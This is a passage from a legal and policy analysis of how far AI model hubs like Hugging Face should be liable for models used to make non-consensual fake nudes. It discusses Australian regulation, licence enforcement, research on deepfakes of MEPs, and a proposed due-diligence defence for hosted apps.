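Australia puts duties on the hub as well. Its regulator, eSafety, enforces an industry standard that took effect in December 2024 and covers platforms that distribute AI models. Under pressure from eSafety, Hugging Face adopted a rule for uploaders that covers child abuse and pro-terror material. It could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it failed to enforce that rule.

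The Australian approach suits hubs better than a rule about individual pictures, because it applies to the model file and doesn't depend on a victim finding anything. However, its scope is narrower than the EU's, because the Australian duties concern the most serious illegal material, not fake nudes of adults in general. eSafety's guide to Hugging Face warns that users have reportedly uploaded models that can generate non-consensual material.

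### Licences as a private remedy

Kestrel's developer might try to stop the hobbyist without waiting for a regulator. Many open-weight models come with licences that forbid certain uses. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibits harming minors and harassing people, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same restrictions on its users. Its definition of a derivative includes a new model trained to imitate the original's outputs.

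Suppose Kestrel has a licence of this kind, but the hobbyist ignored it and labelled Kestrel-Bare as MIT-licensed. Such mislabelling is common on Hugging Face. The developer can argue that the hobbyist broke a contract. That argument is weaker against people who later download Kestrel-Bare, because they never agreed to Kestrel's licence and may not know it exists.

If copyright covered a model's weights, the developer could enforce it against those people. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 software case, a US appeals court held that a user who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But a training program, not a programmer, calculates a model's weights, and US copyright requires a human author, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in the weights. The developer would then have only its contract with the hobbyist, who may be anonymous and have no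 money.

No court seems to have ruled on whether a developer can enforce the use restrictions in an open-weight licence. The developer also has to be willing to enforce them, and doing so may mean paying for a lawsuit and getting bad publicity for its model. The colleague in the photograph was harmed but isn't a party to the licence, so she generally can't enforce it.

Developers can more easily complain to the hub, which doesn't need a court order to remove a model that breaches its licence. Meta's notice to GitHub shows how quickly this can work, although no court tested the copyright claim it relied on. Licences are useful as a reason for a hub to act, but victims shouldn't have to depend on them.

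### Whether hubs should bear more liability

The case for making hubs more responsible is strongest for hosted apps, because the hub supplies the machine, can stop the app, and may earn money from the computing. It is also often the only party a victim can find. Hassan's letter cites Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that companies controlling the infrastructure for generative AI are well placed to limit abuse and should take reasonable steps once they learn of it.

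Some campaigners want such duties along the whole supply chain. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check for such abuse, and the EU ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

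The headline figure from Shultz and colleagues, one in six women members, should be read with care because it covers more than confirmed fake nudes. Eight women, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Many of the other results were pages linking an undressing app beside a politician's biography, or old search entries whose content might never have existed. These are also harmful, but they don't show that someone had made a fake nude of the person. Shultz and colleagues also note that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU, so duties on a large hub would affect it only indirectly.

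The main argument against more liability is that hubs would remove too much, and uploaders would lose lawful models. Suppose a hub thinks there is a 1% chance that hosting an adapter will lead to a €1 million fine. The expected cost is €10,000, and a free adapter earns the hub almost nothing, so the hub will delete it even though it is 99% likely to cause no trouble.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, argues that a broad ban could harm sex workers, consenting adults, researchers and people who test systems for security flaws. It also argues that a provider shouldn't be liable merely because others can adapt or misuse a general-purpose system. The final text partly addresses these objections by requiring only reasonable safeguards. But a cautious hub might still remove general models because it has little certainty about what counts as reasonable.

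Not everyone in that camp opposes a ban. AlgorithmWatch, which signed the joint paper, had welcomed the idea two months earlier in the brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), provided that the ban didn't apply to legitimate uses. The disagreement is mostly about how precisely lawmakers can describe the abuse they want to stop.

Alexandersson adds that strict rules could push people towards less restricted models from anonymous developers in other countries. When Civitai banned models of real people, some of those models did move to another host, but most of the deleted ones did not turn up on Hugging Face. A strict rule can therefore still reduce casual abuse.

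Hubs should face stricter liability for apps they run than for files they store. The law can reasonably require a hub to check that an app for editing photographs of people has a working filter before listing it. For a stored model, the hub should have to act on specific complaints and look for exact copies of files it has already removed, but it should not have to guess what every user might do with every download.

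British company law offers a model for this, which Shultz and colleagues also recommend. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar rule for hosted apps would make the hub liable for the fake nude unless it had tested the Kestrel-Bare app, required a filter and acted on complaints. The defence would have to list those steps in advance, because a hub that knew exactly what it had to do would have much less reason to delete lawful models as a precaution.
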